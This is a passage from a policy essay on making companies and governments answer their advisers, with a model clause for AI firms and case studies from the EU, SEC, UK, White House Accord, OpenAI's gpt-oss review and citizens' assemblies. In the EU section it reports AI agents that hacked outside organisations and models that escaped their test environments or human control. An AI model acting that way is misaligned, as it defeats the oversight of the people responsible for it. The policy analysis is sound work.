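3. Content. The Company shall accept the recommendation, accept a stated part, adopt a stated alternative or reject it. It shall address the Board's reasons and, for anything it accepts, name the action, the date and the test of completion. It shall publish any change to its answer, with reasons, within seven days.
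4. Confidential annex. The Company may move to an annex only details that would reveal a trade secret, help someone exploit a weakness or break the law. It shall publish a description of what it has withheld and why. A reviewer whom both sides have chosen shall read the annex within three working days and may require the Company to publish anything that does not qualify.
5. Extension. The Board may extend the 60 days once, by up to 30 days, if the Company publishes its reasons for asking before the deadline.
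6. Dispute. Silence after a deadline counts as a rejection without reasons. Within 14 days of an answer or a missed deadline, the Board may find that the Company has not met paragraph 3. The Company's directors shall then answer within 14 days. If the Board is still not satisfied, the trust may go to arbitration.
7. Remedy. The arbitrator may order the Company to answer, but not to follow the recommendation. The Company shall pay $25,000 for each day an answer is late, to fund an outside review of the recommendation. It shall also pay the trust's reasonable legal costs.
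8. Changes. The Company may amend this clause only with the trust's written consent, and may end it on 12 months' notice. Recommendations that the Board has already sent keep their protection, and the clause binds any company that takes over the business.

The arbitrator would check whether an answer dealt with the Board's reasons, not whether the Company was right.

The daily payment would reach SB 53's maximum penalty after 40 days. It would fund an outside review, because courts may refuse to enforce a contractual sum that only punishes, and because a review would give the Board some of what the company's answer should have provided. Money for lawyers also matters, since the unions in the Bangladesh cases had to rely on a firm that worked for free. Under a similar provision in OpenAI's memorandum with California, the nonprofit reimburses the attorney general for experts who review certain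 major transactions.

### An illustration: the warning about adult mode

OpenAI had no such agreement with its well-being council, so the following timetable is hypothetical. The council objected to ChatGPT's planned erotic "adult mode" in January 2026. Suppose it had voted on its objection and sent OpenAI a formal recommendation on 15 January.

| Date in 2026 | What the clause would have required or allowed |
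|---|---|
| 22 January | OpenAI publishes whether it will keep to a launch in the first quarter, and why |
| 5 February | Last day for the council to find that answer inadequate |
| 19 February | Last day for the directors to answer again, if the council objected on 5 February |
| 16 March | OpenAI publishes its full answer, unless the council has extended the deadline |

OpenAI could easily have met the first deadline, since it had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. The public would have learned of the disagreement about seven weeks before a newspaper reported it.

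The full answer had to address both of the council's worries. On emotional dependence, OpenAI could have accepted a stated part of the advice, for example by launching only after a study of how attached users became. On minors, it had to do more than tell a newspaper that its age checks met industry standards. The council feared that children would get past the checks, so OpenAI needed to give the error rate, which at times was about 12%. Publishing that number would not help a teenager fool the system, so it belonged in the public part. The signals the system uses to guess age could have gone in the annex.

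OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and put it on hold on 26 March. Under the clause, OpenAI would have had to give an update with its reasons within seven days of each change, the second by 2 April. Those reasons might have shown how much the council's advice influenced the decisions.

The clause would not have stopped OpenAI from launching on 23 January, the day after its first answer. It might also have made the council's advice tamer, and OpenAI might not have signed.

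No existing instrument would have done the same job. SB 53 would not have helped, because dependence on an erotic chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, and the risk categories in OpenAI's framework do not include users' well-being. The attorney general could have raised adult mode at one of the California memorandum's quarterly meetings, but OpenAI's promise in the memorandum to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" is hard to enforce because it does not specify the measures.

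### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A company has good reasons to keep parts of an answer private, since a rival could copy a training method and an attacker could use a description of an unrepaired flaw. But secrecy is easy to overdo, as the other instruments show. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the release of a monitor's report on the bank HSBC after a customer asked to see it, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year. According to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*, the Bangladesh arbitrators kept the two brands' names confidential. Shoppers could therefore learn what one of the brands had paid, but not which brand it was.

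SB 53 strikes a better balance. A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as the reason for secrecy allows, it must describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal. It must also keep the full version for five years. But the Act does not provide for an outside check when the company makes a redaction, so the model clause adds a reviewer to do this.

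Suppose the invented developer rejects the hospital test because running it would expose a flaw in software that many hospitals still use. It could publish: "We reject the test because it would reveal an unrepaired weakness in third-party software. We will run a substitute test by 12 April." The confidential annex would name the software and explain the flaw. Once the software's maker had repaired the flaw, the developer should publish the details, since that reason for secrecy would be gone.

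Trade secrets rarely expire in this way. A company could also put its commercial motives in the annex and call them secret. The reviewer should let it withhold its sales forecast but not the fact that it rejected the delay for the sake of sales, because the board is entitled to know the company's reason.

The annex does not guarantee protection from lawsuits. If someone sues over a death, a court may order the company to hand over the annex along with company emails and minutes. The clause reduces the problem by excluding informal conversations from the duty to respond, but a formal warning that the company rejected would still look bad to a jury.

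### Who can change or end the duty

An arrangement is hardly binding if the company can cancel it as soon as it receives an awkward recommendation. OpenAI's governance framework is weak in this respect. OpenAI's staff propose changes to it, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days of making them. The framework does not give an outside adviser a say.

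The California memorandum is much firmer, since it can end only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before any material change to the safety committee's authority. But a future attorney general could release OpenAI from the memorandum. And the nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up.

A company is unlikely to accept a duty to respond that it can never end, and it may have good reasons to end it. Its advisory board might stop doing useful work, or a new law might require the same answers in another form. The model clause would let the company withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would still have to answer any recommendation it had already received. The notice period would also cover several product launches, and the board could make recommendations about them.

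The company could still weaken the board by replacing its members, just as the US government can weaken its nuclear safety board by leaving seats empty. The trust should therefore appoint the members and set their terms, and the company should pay their fees in advance for the whole notice period.

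## What AI laws and agreements require today

No AI law or agreement in force in late 2026 goes as far as that model clause. The European Union sets a short deadline but does not explicitly ask for reasons, while American securities law asks for a public assessment but sets no date. The table puts the six design questions to five arrangements:

- the EU's scientific panel on AI, which can send official warnings called qualified alerts
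- the Investor Advisory Committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets
- the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights
- the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026
- the United Nations' scientific panel on AI

| Question | EU panel | SEC committee | UK committee | White House Accord | UN panel |
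|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may recommend? | A majority of the panel, on risks from general-purpose models | The committee, on protecting investors | The committee, on human rights | An outside auditor can report on safety controls | Nobody, as the panel only assesses evidence |
| Who must answer? | The AI Office | The SEC | The government | Nobody, though a company team must fix faults | Nobody |
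| What must the answer say? | Whether the office will act or close the alert | An assessment, and any action planned | A reply to the recommendations | Not specified | n/a |
| By when? | Two weeks from a complete alert | "Promptly" | Two months, by custom | No date | n/a |
| Who judges the answer? | Nobody | Nobody, unless someone sues | The committee | A committee of the company's directors oversees the work | n/a |
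| What follows a failure? | Not specified | Possibly a court order to answer | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out | n/a |

### The EU panel's alerts

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to advise it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts include specialists in model evaluation, cyberattacks and biological risk.

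According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model seems capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, according to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu.

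The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. At least 31 of the 60 members (half plus one) must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, or ask the company to take measures, which under the Act can include withdrawing the model from the market. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert.

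This means the AI Office can delay less easily than Meta can, because the regulation has no category for alerts still under assessment. But a request for documents counts as action, so the AI Office could send one on the last day and then take months to decide what to do about the model.

The AI Office can also postpone the deadline by asking the panel for more information. The two weeks run from receipt of a complete alert, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied what the office asked for. Suppose the panel sends an alert about the invented developer's model on 1 March 2027, three weeks before the launch. If the AI Office asks on 10 March how the examiners scored the hospital test, and the panel answers on 17 March, the new deadline is 31 March, nine days after the launch. Such a request may be sensible, but the regulation does not limit how many the AI Office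 can make.

The larger gap is that the same regulation's article on alerts, as worded, does not require the AI Office to give the panel reasons if it decides not to act on a warning of a danger to the whole EU. By contrast, if the Office refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help, it must tell the authority why, and if it finds the panel's request to obtain information from a company unjustified, it must give the panel its reasons.

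This may be a drafting accident. The deadline for alerts refers to "the requesting member" and to substantiating "the request", which makes little sense for an alert sent by a majority of the panel. Nearly the same wording appears in the article on requests for information, so the drafters probably copied the deadline from there and left out the neighbouring paragraph on reasons.

The AI Office's reasons for closing an alert might reveal an investigation, a trade secret or a weakness that attackers could use. That risk would justify withholding the reasons from the public, but not from the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality. Two sentences of reasons would not take long to write, since the AI Office must evaluate the alert before closing it anyway.

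The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights might fill the gap, because it obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and closing an alert is arguably a decision. But the panel is an advisory body inside the Commission's own system and probably could not bring a case. The Commission could settle the matter more easily by amending its own regulation to require the AI Office to notify the panel and state its reasons, as the Office already must for those other refusals.

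It is also uncertain whether the public would ever see an alert. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations that the panel gives as part of its tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act. Those tasks include alerting, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so there is a decent argument that the duty covers alerts. It would still be subject to an exception for trade secrets, other confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests. But the regulation elsewhere mentions alerts separately from the Article 68(3) tasks, and its list of documents to publish does not include alerts or decisions to close them.

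If the AI Office closes an alert that the panel still considers justified, the regulation does not stop the panel from voting again and sending a second alert, which would start a new two-week period. This roughly resembles the American nuclear board's power to reaffirm a recommendation, though the AI Office could close the second alert as quietly as the first.

The panel also depends on the body it advises. The Commission appoints members for two-year terms, decides whether to renew them, and appoints one of them as chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. An expert who wants a second term has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the Commission, though none of this shows that the Commission will punish critics.

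### Influence without an alert

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. The Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months had passed.

The panel has met since then but has apparently issued no alerts. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, describes a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control, but does not mention any alert. Nor does the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The panel could still have issued an alert, because the Commission may not have to publish it.

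After the special meeting, the panel also contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office asked them about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

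OpenAI would not have to answer if the panel wrote to it directly. But if the AI Office asks the same question in a formal request for information, the company must reply, and the Commission can fine it under the Act for an incomplete or misleading answer. The panel therefore benefits from the regulator's powers, much as an ombudsman benefits from reporting to a parliament. So far this route looks more valuable than the alert, which guarantees only a decision by the AI Office.

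But the AI Office decides which questions to send, and the companies' answers go to the regulator, not the public. The panel may see them only if the AI Office grants access. A request for information also doesn't require a company to respond to a recommendation. If the panel thought that OpenAI should stop testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet, a request could establish whether OpenAI still did so, but OpenAI would not have to say whether it accepted the advice.

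The panel can also ask for information on its own initiative if a third of its members authorise one of its appointed rapporteurs to do so. The AI Office has two weeks to process the request. Even if the Office finds the request justified, the regulation provides only that it "may" prepare a decision to question the company. The regulation does not clearly require the Office to give reasons if it then refuses.

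Euronews reports that the investigation also raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does not, the AI Office would have no power to act on the experts' advice, even if they described the danger accurately.

### The SEC's missing assessment

The SEC's duty to respond is older than most AI law and, on paper, better drafted than the EU's. Congress created the Investor Advisory Committee in 2010, as part of the reforms that followed the financial crisis. Whenever the committee submits a finding or recommendation, the U.S. Code (2023) requires the SEC to "promptly issue a public statement" that assesses it and discloses any action the SEC intends to take. Under the next subsection, reproduced in FindLaw's *Investor Advisory Committee*, the SEC need not agree with the committee or act on its advice.

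The drafters were right to make the SEC respond publicly to each recommendation, not just to a report as a whole, and to require an assessment. An assessment has to address the merits, so a bare "no" would not be enough. But Congress required the SEC to respond "promptly" without setting a deadline in days.

In December 2025 the committee gave the SEC something about AI to assess. It adopted a recommendation on what companies should tell investors about AI by 14 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). As Mondaq summarises it, the committee wanted the SEC to require three things of companies that issue securities:

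- Define what they mean by "artificial intelligence".
- Disclose how their directors oversee its use, if they do.
- Report how they use it inside the business and in products for customers, where the effects are material, meaning important to investors.

According to a source the committee cited, 60% of S&P 500 companies regarded AI as a material risk, but only 40% disclosed anything about AI and 15% disclosed how their boards oversaw it. The committee also anticipated the complaint that a single rule would not suit every industry. It proposed letting companies choose their own definition of AI and add the information to reports they already had to file.

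SEC chairman Paul Atkins and commissioner Hester Peirce did not like the idea. Atkins urged the agency to "resist the temptation" to write detailed disclosure rules for every new thing that affects a business. He thought investors could rely on the SEC's existing rules, which set out general principles, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI Related Disclosure Guidance*. Peirce questioned whether disclosure rules needed to "force conformity" on industries that were adopting AI in different ways.

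These remarks by Atkins and Peirce do not count as the SEC's answer. The minutes put their remarks before the lunch break and the vote in the afternoon, so both were commenting on a draft. Atkins (2025) also said in *Remarks at the Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* that his views were his own and not necessarily those of the SEC. The statute puts the duty to respond on the Commission as a body, and its members cannot fulfill it individually by giving speeches.

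The SEC's *Investor Advisory Committee* page lists the recommendation among more than 50 others. The version that the SEC reviewed on 11 August 2026, 250 days after the vote, does not record a response, though the SEC may have published one elsewhere. If it had not responded by then, it would be hard to call any later response prompt. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to respond to an NTSB recommendation, and under that limit the SEC's response would have been due in early March.

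A formal assessment matters even if everyone at the meeting could tell that the SEC was going to refuse, because Atkins's remarks did not address the committee's main point. He relied on the existing rules, but the committee's figures describe what companies disclosed under those rules. In a proper assessment, the SEC would have to say whether the figures were wrong, whether investors did not need the missing information, or whether enforcing the present rules would produce it. Any of these could be a respectable reason for refusing, and the committee could then check it against the next year's company reports.

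The SEC would not need long to write its response, either, because John Gulliver, a member who had studied the recommendation and opposed it, had already filed a written dissent.

In principle, a court could order the SEC to issue the statement. A claimant would have to show an injury and persuade a judge that eight months was too long, even though Congress had set no deadline. For a claimant who mainly wants better disclosure, a statement rejecting the recommendation may not be worth the legal fees.

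### Twenty recommendations to the British government

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, published a report on AI. The report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 59 numbered points, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026). The committee labelled 20 of these points as recommendations to the government and the other 39 as conclusions, so it is clear which points need an answer.

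The committee's main recommendation was a law on AI with an independent regulator that could take dangerous systems off the market. The law would set stricter duties for riskier systems and require advance approval for any that posed a high risk to human rights. Everyone in the supply chain, including the developer, would have to look for such risks. The law would ban some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions. It would also ban developing or providing very powerful systems that risked causing widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control.

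Under the select committee custom, the government had until 14 November to answer. It is unclear whether it did.

When ministers reply, they will find the main recommendation easy to avoid, because they have already agreed with part of it. In July 2024 the government said in the King's Speech, which announces its plans for new laws, that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later it had not introduced a bill. Ministers could truthfully answer that they remain committed to legislating when parliamentary time allows, without telling the committee anything it didn't know in 2024.

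Many of the other recommendations describe parts of the same proposed law. Ministers could respond to all of them by saying they will consider the matter when they prepare a bill, without deciding on any of them. The Climate Change Committee's experience suggests that this is a danger. To reduce it, the committee that made the recommendations could send a follow-up letter asking in which parliamentary session ministers intend to introduce the bill and whether it will include a regulator. Ministers could refuse to answer those questions, but they would find it harder to answer them vaguely.

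### Auditors and the White House Accord

The newest laws and agreements for AI companies mostly concern audits. Illinois requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such laws can improve the advice a company receives, because an auditor with a right of access may find faults that an outside board would miss.

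If an auditor finds that a control failed, the company can ignore the finding unless the law requires it to reply or repair the control. Checking the auditor's qualifications, as California intends to do, makes the finding more credible but does not oblige the company to act on it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53, so a duty to respond there would probably also have to come from promises in the developer's own framework.

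American government auditors use a simple method that lawmakers could adopt for AI. Under their professional standards, auditors ask the audited agency for its views on their findings and recommendations, and include those views in the report. If the agency disagrees, the auditors consider whether its objection is valid and respond to it in the report. If the agency does not comment in time, they can publish anyway and note that it did not comment.

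The White House Accord comes a little closer to a duty to respond than an audit alone would. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring describe four layers of protection that each company is to have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls and fixes any problems, an outside auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

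Suppose the auditor tells the hypothetical developer that the filter meant to stop its model from helping hackers fails in some of the hospital tests. The internal team is supposed to fix the filter, and the directors to oversee the work. This goes further than Meta's promise, which is only to reply.

But the Accord sets no deadline for the repair, so the developer could launch first. It also does not require an answer that outsiders can read. If the team told the directors that the fault was too rare to matter, the auditor would have no right to a reply, and neither the auditor nor the public could contest the reason. A recommendation to delay the launch fits the Accord even less well, because a launch date is not a faulty control.

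Directors who are independent of the company's managers can put real pressure on them and can act faster than a court. But they owe their duties to the company, which would bear the loss from a delayed launch.

The Accord is voluntary. It suggests that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", and Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering similar ideas in the FRONTIER Act. For now, a consumer agency might treat a breach of the Accord as deception. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use one of those meetings to agree that each company will answer its auditor in writing within, say, 30 days and publish the answer without trade secrets. Competitors who set standards together have to be careful about competition law, but a rule about answering auditors would not fix prices or hold back anyone's products.

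The government's own advisers on AI cannot expect an answer either. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials. It is to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the President to respond to some advisers within a year, does not apply to groups made up entirely of federal employees. If the force consists only of officials, Trump can ignore its report without explanation, and the force can also ignore the views of those it consults.

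Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could learn of a planned launch early enough to object, which is often the hardest thing for an outside board to do. But access would not give them a right to a reply. The pledges will amount to a duty to respond only if the companies also commit to answering what the evaluators write, and to letting them publish it if no answer comes.

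### An answer that a developer published anyway

OpenAI has shown that a company can answer outside reviewers properly when it chooses to. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone could download. Because it could not recall the models once they were released, it first trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. It asked outside experts to review this method, including METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

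The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as most urgent. OpenAI reported in its model card, the document that describes the models and their testing, that it had acted on 11 recommendations, including nine of the most urgent. It also listed the three urgent ones it had not adopted and gave a reason for each.

OpenAI's reasons were short but specific. The reviewers had advised it to drop a set of biology questions because they doubted the set's quality. OpenAI kept the set, partly because other developers also used it, which allowed comparisons between models. A reader who thinks a flawed test is worse than none can dispute that reason. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to give the model several attempts at each task in every test and count the best one. OpenAI did this only for some tests and said the results suggested that doing it for the rest would bring little further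 gain. Another laboratory could check that claim because the models are public.

OpenAI had also revised the tests by the time it published the reply with the models, so the reviewers' advice could affect the evidence on which the company based the release.

OpenAI still set the terms of its answer. It chose the reviewers and the subject of the review, which covered its testing method but not the decision to release. It summarised their recommendations in its own words, although METR later published an account of its review. It gave individual reasons for refusing three recommendations, but not for the eight less urgent ones it had not acted on. That seems a sensible way to save effort, and a rule could allow it as long as the reviewers decide what is urgent, as they did here.

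The main weakness is that OpenAI had no duty to do any of this and does not have to do it again. A company is most likely to publish its reasons when it has followed most of the advice and has good grounds for refusing the rest. A duty matters when reviewers object to the launch itself and the company goes ahead because a competitor is about to launch first.

### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They present it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss AI.

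The word "non-prescriptive" means the panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. A duty to respond to recommendations would therefore never apply, because the panel makes none. The restriction is meant to make agreement easier. Countries that disagree about how to regulate AI may still accept a common description of the evidence, and some would probably not have supported a panel that could criticise their laws.

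Governments could accept a weaker duty for the panel's findings by promising to say, within six months of each report, which findings they dispute and on what evidence. English judges already treat an ombudsman's findings in a similar way. If a government had accepted a finding that current tests miss dangerous behaviour, it would then find it harder to tell its parliament that the tests are adequate.

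Even that would need governments' agreement. The states in Lauterpacht's case had accepted the General Assembly's supervision over particular territories, but no government has accepted that supervision over its AI industry.

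## Answering citizens' assemblies

Unlike most commissioners, safety boards and parliamentary committees, a citizens' assembly usually disbands too soon to chase a late answer. The organisers draw dozens of people by lot, balance the group by age, sex and background so that it resembles the population, and give it a few weekends to question experts and agree on recommendations. If a minister responds a year later and evades half of those recommendations, there may be nobody whose job is to object.

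Unlike experts, an assembly's members can also claim to have reached the view that other citizens might reach with the same time and information. The claim has limits, because voters did not choose the members and cannot remove them, and people who give up their weekends for politics may differ from those who decline. For an assembly on housing in East Belgium, the organisers sent 1,000 invitations to fill at most 50 places, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. An elected minister can fairly overrule such a group, but claiming to know better is a poor reason to give people who have spent months on the question.

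### East Belgium's permanent council

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which makes law on subjects such as health and education. In February 2019 the parliament set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. Niessen and Reuchamps (2019), in *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly*, reproduce the decree in English. Both were among the experts who designed the system, which has six steps:

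1. A permanent Citizens' Council chooses the subject. Its 24 members have all sat in an earlier assembly, and each serves for 18 months.
2. An assembly of 25 to 50 residents, aged 16 or over, makes recommendations. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a four-fifths majority.
3. The members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee and the ministers responsible, in public.
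4. The committee and the ministers write an opinion on the recommendations. It must state whether and how to carry them out, and justify each rejection separately.
5. The committee discusses this opinion with the members at a second public meeting.
6. The Citizens' Council follows up what the politicians have accepted. Within a year of the second meeting, the committee holds a third one to discuss progress.

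The fifth step adds a chance to question the people who gave the answer. Bovens treats this as part of accountability, but a duty to respond does not provide it on its own. The sixth step assigns the follow-up to citizens who will still be in office after the other members have left.

Niessen and Reuchamps write that politicians are "supposed" to act on the recommendations unless they give a reasoned opinion against doing so. The decree sets no standard for those reasons, so a weak reason satisfies it as well as a strong one. It therefore creates a duty to respond, and to give reasons for any rejection, rather than a presumption that politicians should follow the recommendations.

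The experts had apparently wanted a stronger duty to respond. According to the opposition party Vivant (2019) in the parliamentary debate, they originally proposed that if 80% of an assembly agreed on a recommendation, its members would work with the parliament's lawyers to turn it into a decree, and the parliament's presidium would vote on the result. This would have forced politicians to vote on a text instead of commenting on an idea. It would also have let a few dozen people decide what parliament had to vote on, which may be why the politicians chose the milder version.

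The decree sets no deadline for the opinion. The Council follows up only on recommendations the politicians have accepted, so refused ones are not considered a second time, unlike under American nuclear safety law.

The first assembly presented its recommendations in early October 2020, and parliament and government had a 30-page opinion ready by mid-December, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. The housing assembly waited 15 weeks for an opinion, from 18 March to 1 July 2022. Its members were due a progress meeting by July 2023, but the parliament invited them to one that October. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends a first progress report after three months and another every six months.

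### What became of 45 recommendations

The first two assemblies dealt with nursing care and with inclusive education, which means teaching children with and without disabilities together. Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024), in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*, sorted the politicians' final answers, and two people coded each answer independently.

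| Final answer | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported as written | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Supported with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Supported with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Exists already, but the authorities will improve it or publicise it better | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Exists already, and needs nothing more | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 31 | 45 |

Politicians supported 26 of the 45 recommendations (58%) in some form. For 11 of those 26, they changed the purpose considerably or used the recommendation only as inspiration for something else. If those 11 are not counted as supported, the share falls to a third. These figures measure only support, because it was too early to tell what the government would carry out.

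The care assembly's first recommendation is an example of a major change. Its members thought that young people preferred the German way of training nurses, in which apprentices are paid while they learn and don't need a university course. They wanted East Belgium to offer several kinds of training, with easy transfers between them. The politicians replied that they could not act without consulting Belgium's Dutch- and French-speaking communities, and that the quality of the training might fall. They offered instead to make it easier for people with a lower qualification in care to continue their studies, which may help some students but is not the training the assembly asked for.

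Some of the refusals were avoidable. The care assembly asked for better access to personal files, which was outside the Community's powers, and other recommendations duplicated existing policies. According to Gebauer and colleagues, nobody had briefed the members on what the Community could do or was already doing. Later assemblies have received an information brochure at the start. The education assembly also lost participants between meetings because of the pandemic. The remaining members did not want to delete their absent colleagues' unfinished ideas, and the politicians later refused many of these ideas.

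The system has led to changes residents would notice. Care homes must now have a council of residents and relatives, the broadcaster BRF reported from the debate that closed the first assembly. The government also created scholarships for student nurses, who must repay the money if they go to work elsewhere. Because the system is permanent, a later assembly can return to a subject after an earlier one has dissolved. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), in 2022 one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

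The overall count is less certain. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or with changes, and that these affected its decisions. The first three assemblies alone made 90 recommendations, so this is under half of the total. The 41 include 20 on housing, but Mehr Demokratie acknowledges elsewhere that no official breakdown shows which housing recommendations the government has carried out fully or in part. Some also matched reforms that ministers were already planning. As with Meta's 80%, readers would need a list of the recommendations counted to check the figure.

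### Citizens who chase the answer

The decree makes the Citizens' Council responsible for following up but does not explain how. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, who attended some of its meetings, report in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies* that the members worked this out as they went, with much help from the parliamentary official who serves as their secretary. The members started a tracker. They felt overwhelmed because the pandemic had delayed the first follow-up until it overlapped with the second, so they decided to hold only one assembly a year.

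The worst moment came over nurses' training. Some Council members met an elected official about it, found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", and resigned. At the final public meeting, politicians accused them of giving up, and one of the citizens accused the politicians of sheer unwillingness. The written answers met the decree's requirements but did not satisfy people who knew that other countries trained nurses the way they wanted.

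Politicians then invited Council members to committee meetings more often and began a closer dialogue with them. The second follow-up passed without a serious quarrel, even though the politicians had refused nearly a third of that assembly's recommendations. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, report that Council members now regularly meet the ministers and committee chairs and sit in on committee sessions, which is more than the original decree required.

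Parliament has also gained more say over the choice of topics. According to BRF, after the system's first five years Parliament amended the decree so that its presidium could propose topics for the Council to choose from. Velghe and colleagues add that at least one of the chosen topics must now come from the presidium. This should produce more useful answers, much as the Law Commission benefits when a department confirms its interest in advance. But it also lets the politicians who must answer avoid questions they would rather not face.

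East Belgium is small enough for a citizen to meet a minister easily, and most of its members of parliament have another job. A national government would probably need more staff and firmer deadlines to answer an assembly's recommendations in the same way. Researchers at the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggested that any permanent assembly in Luxembourg could include reasoned responses and citizens' follow-up committees from the start.

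### France and the promise of "no filter"

The French climate convention had no permanent council, but it came with a more ambitious promise. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests over fuel taxes and living costs. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, were asked to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to send the most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation, according to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020).

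In June 2020 the members adopted a report of 149 proposals, with 95% of the votes cast in favour. Eight days later Macron used what he called his "jokers" to refuse three of them: a lower speed limit on motorways, a levy on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He said he would pass on the other 146 unfiltered, "either to the government, to Parliament, or directly to the French people" (The Connexion, *French President drops climate idea to lower motorway speed*).

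Macron's promise covered where the proposals would be sent, so ministries could still change proposals that reached them unaltered. He could therefore claim to have accepted 98% of them before anyone had drafted a law. In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% as taken up. Both figures could be right, because Reporterre was measuring what the government had done with the proposals, while Macron was describing what he had passed on.

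On 21 June 2020, the environmental network Réseau Action Climat chose 14 important proposals as tests of Macron's response. He had not yet replied, so the network could not fit the tests to his answers. It later checked his speech against the 14 proposals in *Les annonces d'Emmanuel Macron passées au crible des marqueurs de la reprise* (2020).

Réseau Action Climat found that the government's budget bill for 2021 left out 12 measures that the network thought belonged there and that the government had counted as wholly or partly in effect. One was the convention's proposal to promote compostable packaging made from plants until single-use plastic packaging disappeared. The network's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* quotes a comment in which the government cited €80 million to help local authorities deal with organic waste. That money may be useful, but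 it mainly pays for handling packaging after people throw it away. The network wanted tougher climate policy, so its choice of tests was hardly neutral, but anyone could compare the convention's proposal with the government's comment.

In December 2020 Macron met the members again (CESE, *Echanges entre les membres de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, 2020) and promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution. He needed both houses of parliament to agree on the wording before he could hold it. They could not, and the plan lapsed in July 2021.

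In February 2021, 120 of the 150 members met again by video to grade the government. They gave it an average of 2.5 out of 10 for how far its decisions on their proposals would help France approach the 40% target, Natura Sciences reported. The climate bill had not yet reached its main debate, and some members had already given evidence to the committee examining it, so legislators could still use the grade.

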